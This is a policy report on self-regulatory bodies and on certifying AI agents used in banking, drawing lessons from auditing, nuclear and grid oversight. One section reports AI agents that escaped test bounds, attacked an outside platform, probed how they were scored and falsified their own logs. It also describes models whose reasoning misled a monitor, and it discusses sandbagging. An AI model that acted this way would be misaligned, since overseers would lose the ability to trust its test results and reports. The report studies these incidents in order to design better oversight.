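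China agreed to inspections in 2022, after a US law put Chinese companies at risk of removal from American stock exchanges. Inspectors examined eight audits by KPMG's firm in mainland China and PwC's in Hong Kong, and found serious deficiencies in seven. The result suggests that registration and shared standards had not been enough, though eight audits are too few to judge a whole market and first inspections often go badly.

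### The accounting board's weaknesses, and its position in 2026

Public inspection also has problems. *Auditing the Auditors* (Lennox and Pittman, 2010) found that clients did not treat the PCAOB's reports as a useful signal of quality, although they had responded to the old peer reviews. By law, the PCAOB keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year. This gives firms a reason to improve but hides from clients which firms had the worst problems.

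KPMG hired people from the PCAOB and, before some inspections, learned from leaked information which of its audits inspectors would examine. KPMG staff then revised the records of audits they had already finished. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019 for this and for cheating on training exams. A bank that knew which of its loan agent's conversations an inspector would sample could similarly revise the records of those conversations.

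The PCAOB entered 2026 with its legal powers intact but in a weaker position. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it and moved its work to the SEC, but the provision failed in the Senate on procedural grounds. Its chair, Erica Williams, left that July at the request of the SEC's chairman. The SEC then approved a 2026 PCAOB budget about 9% smaller than the previous one and appointed a new board, chaired by a former partner of the accounting firm EY.

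A supervising agency can also reduce an inspector's resources and replace its leaders. The studies of inspection cover earlier years, so they cannot show whether the benefits will last under the new leadership.

### Nuclear operators, their regulator and their insurer

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a popular example of successful self-regulation. US nuclear companies founded it in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO sends teams of experts, including engineers from other operators, to examine each plant about every two years. It grades the plants and shares the grades privately with the industry's chief executives. According to INPO, a typical plant had about seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s and almost none by 2010.

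INPO has a statutory backstop in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which keeps its own inspectors at every plant and can close one. King and Lenox report that INPO twice passed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which then inspected the plant itself and in one case ordered a shutdown.

INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little response. The NRC closed the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent a severe letter to the company's board, and the company's top executives soon left. INPO's knowledge of the plant was useful, but the company seems to have acted on it only after the NRC's closure stopped the plant from earning money.

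Insurance provides some of the pressure that might otherwise have to come from a law. Nuclear plant operators jointly own an insurer that requires INPO membership and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums, so membership is close to compulsory even though no statute requires it. US law also makes every operator contribute if the damages from an accident exceed the plant's own liability cover, so each company has money at stake in the others' safety.

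It is very hard to tell how much INPO itself contributed, partly because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also point out in a draft paper that when almost every firm in an industry joins a programme at the same time, researchers have no comparison group.

### Whether improvement would have come anyway

Each of these reforms followed a disaster, which might have frightened firms into being more careful even without new rules. Some improvement would also be likely by chance, since a very bad year is usually followed by a more ordinary one.

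The chemical studies avoid much of this problem, because the Bhopal disaster frightened members and non-members alike. Lamoreaux's study does too, because every auditor of a US-listed company knew about Enron but the PCAOB could inspect only some of those auditors. The grid and nuclear records have no such comparison.

The date of NERC's draft law only slightly helps separate the law's effects from those of the 2003 blackout. The text was ready four years before the blackout, so Congress did not devise the rules in a rush afterward. But the blackout still determined when the law passed, and companies may have started cutting back trees near power lines long before anyone could fine them.

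The history of the power grid also suggests that the fear of another disaster fades. The industry reformed itself voluntarily after the 1965 blackout, but 38 years later violations of its voluntary rules contributed to a much larger one. A law may matter more in the decades after a disaster, as memory of it fades, than in the first few years. Most studies cover too short a period to test this.

### Which ingredients the evidence can separate

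| Ingredient | Responsible Care | The grid since 2007 | Company auditors under the PCAOB | INPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory membership | No | Yes | Yes | In practice, through insurance |
| Public approval of rules | No | Yes, by FERC | Yes, by the SEC | No |
| Public penalties | Only for breaking environmental or safety law | Yes | Yes | Only for breaking the NRC's rules |
| Public inspection of the inspector | No | Yes, FERC oversees NERC | Yes, the PCAOB inspects auditors | Partial, the NRC inspects the same plants |

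The evidence is strongest for inspecting the inspectors. Auditors, who inspect companies' accounts, seem to have done better work where a public body could examine it. The re-checks in Gujarat also support this. The certification that Responsible Care introduced in 2005 did not noticeably help, perhaps because the certifiers did not measure results and no public authority checked their work.

The evidence for compulsory membership is weaker. Poor performers joined the chemical industry's voluntary programme, and poor performers among auditors left their compulsory system, but the two industries differ in too many other ways for this comparison to settle the matter. The evidence for having a public agency approve the rules is that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has refused to loosen oversight, but there is no measurement of how those refusals affected blackouts.

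No comparison isolates the effect of public penalties, although the theory of SROs predicts that the threat of public action makes private bodies work harder. The nearest evidence again comes from Gujarat, where the plants that cut their pollution most were the ones the regulator was most likely to punish. Many of NERC's penalties are zero dollars, but fines may still be necessary, since a company may fix a minor fault because a serious one could cost it millions.

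A supervising agency could produce better evidence by introducing the parts of a statutory backstop one at a time. If 50 banks belonged to a self-regulatory organization (SRO) for AI agents, the agency could re-check the SRO's audits of 25 randomly chosen banks in the first year and add the rest in the second. If the SRO's auditors reported many more faults at the first 25 banks than at the others during the first year, the re-checks would be the likely reason, since a scandal that year would affect both groups.

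## Whether a certifier can measure what an AI agent will do

Re-checks can expose an auditor who misreports what an AI agent did. Even an honest auditor, though, has the harder task of predicting from a limited set of tests how the agent will treat customers next month, when it may be running on a newer model.

### What an audit would examine

An audit of the household's loan agent would probably start by checking which accounts it can read, which tools it can use, and how much it can pay to whom. This is fairly easy if these permissions are in a form that software can check. *Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) gives an example from MolTrust, a company that runs such a system. The record lists what an agent may and may not do, caps the value of each transaction, allows 20 actions an hour, and has an expiry date and an address where anyone can check whether the issuer has revoked it. The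 auditor should also try to break each limit. The model can ignore a spending limit in its instructions, but a limit in the payment software blocks the payment whatever the model proposes.

The auditor would then compare the agent's logs with records that other firms hold. If the card network has a payment that the bank's log lacks, the log is incomplete.

Next, the auditor gives the agent test tasks, which might involve invented households with joint accounts, missing debts or bills they cannot pay, and sees what it recommends. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that components which are safe separately can be unsafe together, so the auditor should test the whole agent with its real tools and permissions. It calls changes that leave the audited setup different from the one in use "configuration drift". Adding a tool or relaxing a filter can cause this, even if the model stays the same.

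The auditor could check how the bank handles incidents by staging a fault and timing the response. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that an automatic off-switch works only if someone anticipated what should trigger it, and that undoing an agent's actions requires a safe state to return to. A bank can stop further payments, but it may not be able to recover money already sent or cancel a loan the household has signed.

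Finally, the auditor would ask the bank for a list of every change since the last test, including those made by the model's developer, and check the logs for changes the bank left out.

### Four levels of assurance

How much an auditor can conclude depends on access. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" in January 2026 for audits of leading AI developers. A body that oversees banks could adapt them.

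| Level | Length | Access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Usually a few weeks | Queries to several versions of a system, and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Some of the system's internals, samples of logs, incident records, and interviews across the company | Problems outside the samples, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
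| 3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, and any decision or process | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records from the computing hardware, and short-notice inspections by several teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

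The costs are rough estimates. Auditors had run early pilots at level 1 when the paper appeared. The paper projected that level 2 would become possible by mid-2026, and that levels 3 and 4 might be ready during 2027 if large investments began soon.

At level 1, an auditor of the loan agent could pose as a customer and read the instructions the bank supplied. At level 2, the auditor could also repeat a sample of the bank's own tests and confirm that the tested agent is the one customers use. This should cost less than auditing a frontier developer, because a loan agent performs a much narrower range of tasks. But the bank cannot grant access to the inside of a model it rents. The auditor would need the developer's consent for that, or a law that compels the developer to cooperate.

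### Checks that need an independent certifier

Some of the best evidence about an agent could come from the computers it runs on. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, a feasibility study from September, rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting AI systems in use. Fifteen of them have a technical basis that major providers already offer. Ansari then rated how useful each would be under several kinds of authority, and industry self-regulation did worst. It could use one of the 20 as a primary tool and 12 in a supporting role, and four would do no useful work. Ansari rated the other three as blocked:

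- hardware attestation, in which a sealed part of the computer confirms which model handled a request
- zero-knowledge proofs, which would show mathematically that a given model produced an output without revealing the model
- hardware-backed certificates for individual outputs

Any of these would help an auditor confirm that the model behind a household's recommendation was the one that passed the tests. But each needs a trusted outsider to check the evidence, and an industry whose standards are set only by its own members doesn't have one.

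Ansari notes that the study defines self-regulation as having no independent certifying institution. An industry consortium that set up accredited laboratories or independent auditors would fall outside that definition, and its ratings could be higher. The result is therefore evidence against firms vouching for one another, but not against an SRO with independent certifiers.

A law would not make all three checks available either. Under domestic regulation, Ansari rates hardware attestation as a supporting tool, but zero-knowledge proofs and output certificates as irrelevant for now because no provider offers them. On the study's scale, both need roughly five to ten more years of research. These ratings are largely one researcher's judgement. A second rater rated the readiness of seven of the 20 mechanisms and gave five of them the same rating as Ansari.

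### Thirty thousand clean trials

Suppose a certifier wants to show that the loan agent makes a serious mistake less than once in 10,000 cases. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials would be 0.9999 to the power *n*. For 95% confidence, the certifier must get that chance down to 5%, which takes about 30,000 trials:

0.9999^30,000 ≈ 0.05

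India's Account Aggregator network handles roughly 700,000 consents a day. If agents handled them all and failed on one in 10,000, there would be 70 failures a day, or more than 25,000 a year.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 7,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 70 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 7 |

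The daily figures assume one task per consent and agents that only just meet the standard, though agents that pass could be much better. The test can also reject good agents. An agent that fails once in 100,000 cases would have about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 trials. The certifier could allow one failure, but would then need about 47,000 trials to support the same claim.

The figure of 30,000 also assumes, among other things, that the trials are independent. If the certifier tested the agent 100 times on each of 300 invented households, and the agent's mistakes depended mostly on the household, the results would provide little more evidence than 300 independent trials, which would only be enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100.

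The trials also have to resemble real use, which is difficult when real customers include people trying to trick the agent. And the certifier has to recognise every failure. If reviewers noticed only half of them, the certifier would need 60,000 trials. Software can recompute the cost of 30,000 loans almost for free, but a person who spent ten minutes judging each recommendation would need 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work.

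At 700,000 consents a day, the Indian network would produce 30,000 real cases in about an hour. Live use therefore provides evidence much faster than laboratory testing, although any failures it reveals will have affected customers.

### A tenfold change during a one-year certificate

The calculation also assumes that the agent stays the same. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, runs a benchmark on which the length of task AI can complete has recently been doubling about every 3.6 months. A year contains 3.3 such periods, so the length would grow about tenfold during a one-year certificate:

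2^(12 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 10

METR measures a model by the longest task it can complete half the time. It defines a task's length as the time a skilled person would need. If a certifier tests a model that can manage 20-hour tasks, the model's successor a year later could manage tasks of about 200 hours, or five working weeks.

This projection assumes that the trend continues for another year and that the bank adopts new models as they appear. Growth would be about threefold if the doubling time were twice as long, and there would be no growth if the bank kept the same model all year.

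It also assumes that progress on METR's tasks carries over to lending. Those tasks are mostly about software and do not test whether models recommend suitable loans. Epoch AI, a research organisation that has also found that AI progress has accelerated, cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to verify.

A more capable model is not necessarily more dangerous, but an older model's test results are weak evidence about it. The newer model might compare loans more accurately, and it might also find a way around a restriction when the older model did not. METR measures the length of the tasks a model completes half the time. That success rate is far below what a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 requires, so the measure is of little use for judging how reliably a model does a routine job.

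### When a certificate should expire

A shorter certification period would help somewhat. At METR's rate, task length would grow by a factor of about 1.8 in three months. But a bank could replace its model the day after certification, so the expiry date matters less than what happens after a model change.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends checking things more often the faster they change. Auditors would examine a company's governance once or twice a year, review major events such as a new release when they happen, and use software to monitor the system's behaviour continuously. The paper acknowledges that there is no consensus on how large a change should trigger re-certification.

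A strict rule ends the certificate after any software change, as Sahamati's does on paper. If the agent changed every week and each change required 30,000 new trials, the certifier would have to run about 1.6 million trials a year. That might be affordable for automatic checks of payments and loan costs, but hardly for checks that need human reviewers.

A more practical scheme might require 3,000 automatic trials after every update, and the full 30,000 after the bank changes the model or adds a payment tool. The bank could also release each major update to a few customers first. If its agent handles 10,000 requests a day, sending 1% of them to the new version for a week would test it on 700 requests. A fault that affects 1 request in 100 would almost certainly appear in that sample, but one that affects 1 in 10,000 would have only a 7% chance of appearing.

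If the certifier repeated the same tests every week, the provider could tune its agent to pass them, so the certifier would have to keep some tests secret and replace them regularly. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that companies promise not to view or keep auditors' test material, or train models on it, without the auditors' consent. It also suggests planting recognisable data in the tests so that auditors can find out whether a company trained a model on them.

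### How tests misled developers in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of its bounds and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test calculated their scores. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible, which gave them a reason to look for a way to cheat.

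A high score on a test like this may reflect an agent's skill at manipulating the test. The agents also experimented with falsifying their own records, and METR found small falsified entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A bank should therefore store its agent's logs where the agent can't change them.

In September, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Nothing in Anthropic's pre-release testing had indicated misbehaviour this serious. The company had never run a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real. It said that designing tests that represent how a system behaves in real use is an open research problem.

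Anthropic then built a simulated version of the most serious incident. The model from that incident took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. But the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result means for the real world. A certifier would have the same difficulty interpreting results from any agent that can recognise a test.

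An agent might also do worse work than it can without saying so. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls deliberate underperformance "sandbagging" and lists it among the behaviours that can invalidate a test. For example, a model might hide an ability because showing it would trigger extra safety measures.

A certifier could check whether the loan agent behaves differently in tests by giving it the same cases twice, once as an announced audit and once as ordinary customer requests. If the agent gave poor advice in 10% of the audited cases and 16% of the ordinary ones, the certifier would need about 500 cases of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a difference in rare failures would take far more cases.

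The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic are more relevant to certifiers than to bank customers, because they show that well-funded developers with full access to their own models failed to anticipate serious misbehaviour. An SRO with less access should expect to miss things too. The incidents are not evidence that loan agents are likely to attack other companies. The models were doing hacking exercises without some of the usual safeguards, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

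The incidents also weaken Ansari's primary tool for a self-regulating industry, letting outsiders read a model's written reasoning. Anthropic tested monitors that read this reasoning after the event and found that they would have missed its most serious incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic had also relied too much at first on what its models wrote about their beliefs, and it corrected its first account of the incidents. An auditor of the loan agent should give more weight to what the agent did than to its explanation.

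### What outsiders found once they had access

METR's investigation shows how much a small team can learn. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They read transcripts of about 1,300 agents' actions and reasoning, went through more than 70,000 messages and files, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. This was enough to reconstruct how the attack began, how the agents divided the work and why they took part.

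METR also checked whether its records were complete. It drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that had written it. From this it estimated that its records covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on their main message board. A bank's auditor could similarly draw 100 payments at random from the card network's records and look for each one in the agent's log.

OpenAI had considerable control over the investigation. It decided which dates were in scope and could remove non-public information from the published report, although METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what the report notes. For the first two visits, METR worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and received a much broader set only for the third. METR accepted no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

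METR also admits that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its decisions about drafting and redactions. A supervising agency with a legal right to the records would not need an invitation, and could pass that right on to the investigators it appoints.

An investigation can be slow even when investigators have access. METR wants independent investigators to look for root causes as well, including whether a model's training reinforced the misbehaviour. The Decoder reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. METR's agreement with Anthropic to investigate the Claude incidents runs for an initial eight weeks. A bank would not want to stop using its loan agent for that long, so a certifier might block the agent's payments but let it keep reading accounts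 until the investigation ends.

### Engineers and budgets

Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, suggests about $1 million a year as a benchmark for what a good AI engineer costs. Public bodies pay far less. Gardhouse and colleagues compared base pay for technical staff:

| Employer | Base pay for technical staff |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000–109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | $126,000–175,000 |
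| METR | $200,000–340,000 |
| Leading AI companies, European offices | $241,000–422,000, with some above $724,000 |

The figures leave out company shares, which can be a large part of an engineer's pay, so they are not directly comparable with Thomas's benchmark. The EU AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025, including lawyers, economists and policy analysts. METR had about 30 people, who focused almost entirely on risks from AI agents.

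The minimum net worth India requires of Sahamati, about $200,000, would pay for one of Thomas's engineers for ten weeks. That is only the legal minimum, and Sahamati can raise more from fees. FINRA has much more money, and the $50 million it decided to return to its member firms could have paid for 50 such engineers for a year.

A team of 20 would cost $20 million a year at that rate. If 50 banks split this equally, each would pay $400,000 a year, which a large bank could easily afford but a small one might not. Spread over India's 700,000 consents a day, the same budget is about eight cents per consent. Thomas proposes a charge on companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to everyone who uses AI. This would make the body less dependent on any one developer's money.

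Lending specialists and ordinary programmers could together check loan costs and payment limits. Engineers who cost $1 million each would be needed mainly to find out whether an agent behaves differently in tests than in real use, or why an update changed its advice. Money is therefore a serious obstacle for a small SRO but probably not for an industry of large banks. Recruitment may be harder than funding, because AI companies want the same people.

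### Shared laboratories and borrowed engineers

Banks could reduce the cost of testing agents by sharing a test facility. If 50 banks built their agents on three models, the facility could test each model once and then examine each bank's instructions, tools and permissions separately. It could also afford a better collection of test cases than any one bank could.

Concentrating testing in one facility also carries risks. All four of Anthropic's incidents occurred in tests built by the same outside partner. A mistake at a shared facility could likewise affect every bank's agent, and if its tests missed a fault, every agent with that fault would pass.

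A public facility would need strict safeguards too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an incident in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions on the live internet during the UK AI Security Institute's own testing, for which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. A laboratory for loan agents could avoid most of this danger by using invented accounts and a simulated payment system, though an agent might then recognise the simulation.

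Member firms could also lend engineers to the certifier. Thomas would have them serve on the technical committees that draft rules, while permanent staff who report to the body's board carry out the audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly suggests that people who recently left an AI company could work on narrow technical questions but not lead an audit. This division makes sense for bank agents because an engineer on loan from a model developer could explain how to test for hidden underperformance without deciding whether the developer's own model had passed.

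Engineers on loan to a certifier would still know its tests when they went back to their employers. The certifier could reduce this risk by keeping them away from the secret test cases, but it would then lose some of the expertise it borrowed them for.

### Monitoring in live use

Software could check every transaction, which no team of auditors could do. Anthropic reports that its new monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour from its incidents. This is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew what the behaviour looked like when it ran the test.

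False alarms are a problem when failures are rare. Suppose agents handle 700,000 consents a day and 70 go wrong. A monitor that catches all 70 but also flags 1% of the good cases would raise about 7,000 false alarms. If each alarm took ten minutes to review, the reviews would take nearly 150 people every day. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would reduce that to about 16 people, and one alarm in 11 would be genuine.

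AI could also review the alarms, but METR's experience suggests caution. METR had AI agents analyse most of the transcripts because there were too many for people to read. The agents made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time, and they tended to accept the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. Even so, METR could not have done the investigation in six days without them. People could check a random sample of the AI reviewer's decisions each week, including cases it dismissed, to estimate how often it was wrong.

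Monitoring also requires someone to act on the results. A bank might hesitate to stop a profitable agent because of an ambiguous alarm, and a voluntary SRO might hesitate to force the bank to stop it. The certifier could set thresholds in advance. For example, payments could halt automatically if more than a given share of recommendations fail the cost check. A supervising agency could make those thresholds binding.

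### Certificates for narrow uses

The most convincing answer to the measurement problem is to certify only limits on what an agent can do, because no amount of testing can show that it will always behave well. For an agent that spends a household's money, a certifier can examine the payment software and confirm that it rejects any amount above the household's limit and that the agent has no other way to pay. This conclusion does not depend on predicting the model's behaviour, so it can still hold after a change of model, as long as the payment software stays the same. A bug in the payment software could make the conclusion wrong, but engineers have long experience of testing that kind of software.

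A certifier can make some advice checkable in the same way. It could require separate software to calculate the total cost of the old and new loans and show both figures to the household before the household signs. The household in the example could still take the loan with the lower monthly payment, but it would know that this loan costs about 790 more in total, even if the agent mentioned only the monthly payment.

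It still takes judgement to decide whether the agent searched widely enough, or should have told the household to speak to a debt adviser. A certifier could use a random sample to estimate how often the agent gets these things right, and publish the result with its margin of error. This would help a bank choose between two agents, but it would be far from enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

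A narrow certificate is also easy to oversell. If a certifier had checked only the payment limits, the bank could still advertise a "certified AI adviser", and most customers would assume that someone had checked the advice. The SRO could prescribe how banks describe the certificate and withdraw it from a bank that didn't comply. A large bank whose customers trusted its name anyway might accept losing the certificate, so the rule would be stronger if a public authority could also fine the bank for misleading them.

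## Proposals for a federally supervised body for AI, and the legal limits

Backing an industry certificate with public penalties requires an industry body and an agency to supervise it, and the United States has neither for AI. Several people proposed creating both during 2026, but nearly always to oversee developers of frontier models rather than firms that deploy agents.

### From an April article to a stalled order

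In April, Thomas argued that competition keeps AI companies from spending enough on safety, because a company that tests for longer releases its models later and loses customers and investors. Rules binding every leading developer would, in Thomas's view, remove this disadvantage. Thomas wanted Congress to create a supervising agency, which would recognise the Frontier Model Forum as the developers' self-regulatory organisation (SRO). Most leading developers already belong to the Forum.

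The Trump administration's June executive order provided for voluntary tests in the 30 days before a model's release and ruled out mandatory licensing, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). But that same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks (Ramzanali and Lenhart, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, 2026).

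Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), also from June, proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization" modelled on bodies such as FINRA and NERC. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a similar plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on July 14. Under his plan, developers would share models for review up to 30 days before release. Sharing would be voluntary until the tests had proved effective, and then a condition of release in the US. Hassabis did not specify who would decide that the tests were good enough. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wanted a precise roadmap from the voluntary stage to the mandatory one.

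Within days, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. The report, which appears in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), left open what the body would test, who would pay for it and what the SEC would do. Under the plan, Wall Street firms as well as AI companies would help set safety standards, so the firms setting them would include some that deploy agents.

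The administration also circulated a draft executive order for an AI SRO, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told President Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23, three Republicans and three Democrats in Congress introduced H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. Instead of creating an SRO, the bill would have an under secretary of commerce write rules for developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026). The largest developers would have to hire independent verification organisations licensed by the under secretary.

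*FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation per day. A developer that broke one rule for 30 days would risk at most $30 million, which is small compared with the billions it may have spent training a model. The power to issue emergency orders is probably a stronger deterrent. According to BillTrack50, the commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override state laws on AI transparency, audits and incident reports.

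Fathom, which supports the bill, likes that it would make licensed verifiers compete and let the government revoke their licences. Gujarat's regulator could also decertify dishonest pollution auditors, but the auditors reported only about a third of violations. If AI developers can choose their verifiers, the threat of revocation may not keep verifiers honest either.

By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists only the FRONTIER Act's introduction and its referral to two committees. The bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

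In early December the United States still had no self-regulatory organisation (SRO) for AI. Some states have gone further than Congress. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that Illinois will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, and that California will soon start designating and overseeing organisations that verify AI risks.

### How the plans for an SRO compare

The Bessent plan is too vague to compare in detail. The other proposals differ most on who sits on the board and who punishes developers.

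| | Thomas, April | Google, June | Hassabis, July | Thomas, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Developers above thresholds such as computing power, revenue or research spending | Developers of frontier models, initially those above 10^26 operations | Developers whose models reach set benchmark scores | Developers with a model trained on at least 10^26 operations |
| Board | One seat per firm, plus independent directors | Independent and industry members, numbers left open | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Two or three more independent members than industry ones |
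| Rule approval | Agency approves; minor changes take effect at once | Federal oversight, agency not chosen | Federal oversight, agency not chosen | Agency approves every rule and can write its own |
| Enforcement | SRO can suspend models, fine developers or bar them | Yearly outside audits; penalties left open | Review before release, later mandatory | SRO examines; agency handles suspensions and large fines |
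| Funding | Fees from developers | Industry | Mostly industry | Charge on computing providers |
| Foreign and open-weight models | Not addressed | Mutual recognition between countries | Covered if they reach the frontier | Covered, without a vote for foreign firms |

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, so its developer can't control or even see how people use it.

Google's proposal has the weakest audits, at least at first. Auditors would use a standard set of documents to check whether a developer had followed its own published safety framework. The developer could fix any faults before the report became final, and only the self-regulatory organization would receive the report. These audits resemble the chemical industry's certification, which examined management systems and had no detectable effect on emissions. Google expects the audits to cover substantive standards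 once these exist.

Hassabis proposes that the body test the models themselves, using benchmarks it might update every quarter and eventually its own secret tests. Some tests would look for deception or attempts to get around safeguards. Those results would be useful to a bank choosing a model for its loan agent, although none of the tests would involve loans.

### Thomas's July design

Thomas published a fuller design on July 30 that changed several parts of the April plan. The supervising agency would be built around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already evaluates frontier models for the Commerce Department. Thomas thinks the SEC knows how to oversee an SRO but lacks the technical staff and security clearances to judge a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The agency would also control the membership threshold, because existing members would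 be tempted to set it to their own advantage.

Members would elect the industry's representatives to the board, so no firm would be entitled to a seat. A candidate for an independent seat would need majority support from the industry governors and, separately, from the sitting independent governors. The agency could veto the candidate. Thomas expects this process to produce independent governors whom the industry respects.

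The double vote also gives the industry a veto over candidates. If the board had seven independent governors and five from industry, three of the industry governors could block anyone they considered too strict, even if all seven independent governors supported that person. Over several elections, this veto could matter more than the independent majority. Thomas borrowed the independent majority from FINRA, which is now trying to drop it.

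Thomas expects that an SRO left to itself would write one acceptable set of rules and then stop. To prevent this, the agency could demand a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and impose its own if the SRO's response was inadequate. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can make such demands of NERC, and the SEC can rewrite FINRA's rules. In DeMarzo and colleagues' theory, such a threat works only if the agency can carry it out. To make the threat credible, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would need to be much more stable than it was in 2026, when, Kahn reports, its director resigned after about three months.

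SRO staff would audit developers' practices, from selecting training data to monitoring models after release, and would include models used only internally. Other staff would design the tests. A developer that disputed a finding would first enter a settlement process aimed at fixing the problem. If that failed, the dispute would go to a formal decision, which could be appealed to the SRO's board, the agency and a federal court. The SRO could order extra tests or closer monitoring, while the agency would normally handle suspensions and large fines. The agency could also punish the SRO for neglecting its duties.

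Thomas also proposes that each developer appoint safety officers, who would form a committee across companies that could communicate directly with the SRO's board. The SRO could license the officers who sign off on safety tests and revoke the licence of any officer who signed a false report. An honest officer who came into conflict with an employer could keep the licence and use it at another company.

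Foreign developers would have to meet the same standards but could not vote on them. Cloud companies and other US firms could not offer access to a closed foreign model until the SRO had certified the US version. The agency would keep a register of open-weight models that had passed its tests. A company that deployed one would have to attest, under threat of a penalty, that it had not retrained the model to weaken its safeguards or make it more dangerous. Thomas concedes that determined individuals would still get hold of foreign models, and expects the rules to work better for businesses.

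### Whether the industry would capture the body

Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, accepts that an SRO could be part of AI regulation but not all of it. Steele is a former Treasury official writing for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, doubts that FINRA polices brokers adequately even under SEC oversight, and expects an AI version without that kind of oversight to be even weaker.

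Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, said that some larger brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply, according to Kahn. In the first year that FINRA had the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it applied the label to none. Kahn cites SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms on securities disputes and found at least 13 brokerages that it thought deserved the label.

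Thomas replies that AI companies already influence policy through private lobbying, and that an SRO would at least move some of that influence into a public process. Thomas also expects rivals to want one another inspected, because each rule burdens some developers more than others. That is plausible for a rule that only one company finds hard to meet, but much less so for one that all of them would like to see neglected, such as a requirement to run expensive tests before every update.

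In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose limiting what industry money pays for. They compare industry-funded evaluation to the credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the issuers of the securities they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They also doubt that a majority of public governors is enough, because the governors' own interests can shift over time. In their design, no industry money would go into defining what counts as safe. AI companies would pay for shared testing equipment, and public-interest institutions such as the research organisation RAND would do the evaluations. Each company would commit money and access to its models together for several years, so that it could not quietly withdraw either after a bad result.

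This proposal addresses inspectors' dependence on the firms they inspect more directly than Thomas's board does, but Nguyen and colleagues do not say where the neutral funding would come from. They acknowledge that no institution has yet evaluated frontier models at scale. They would certify a company's processes and monitoring rather than a single version of a model.

### Whether incumbents would shut out rivals

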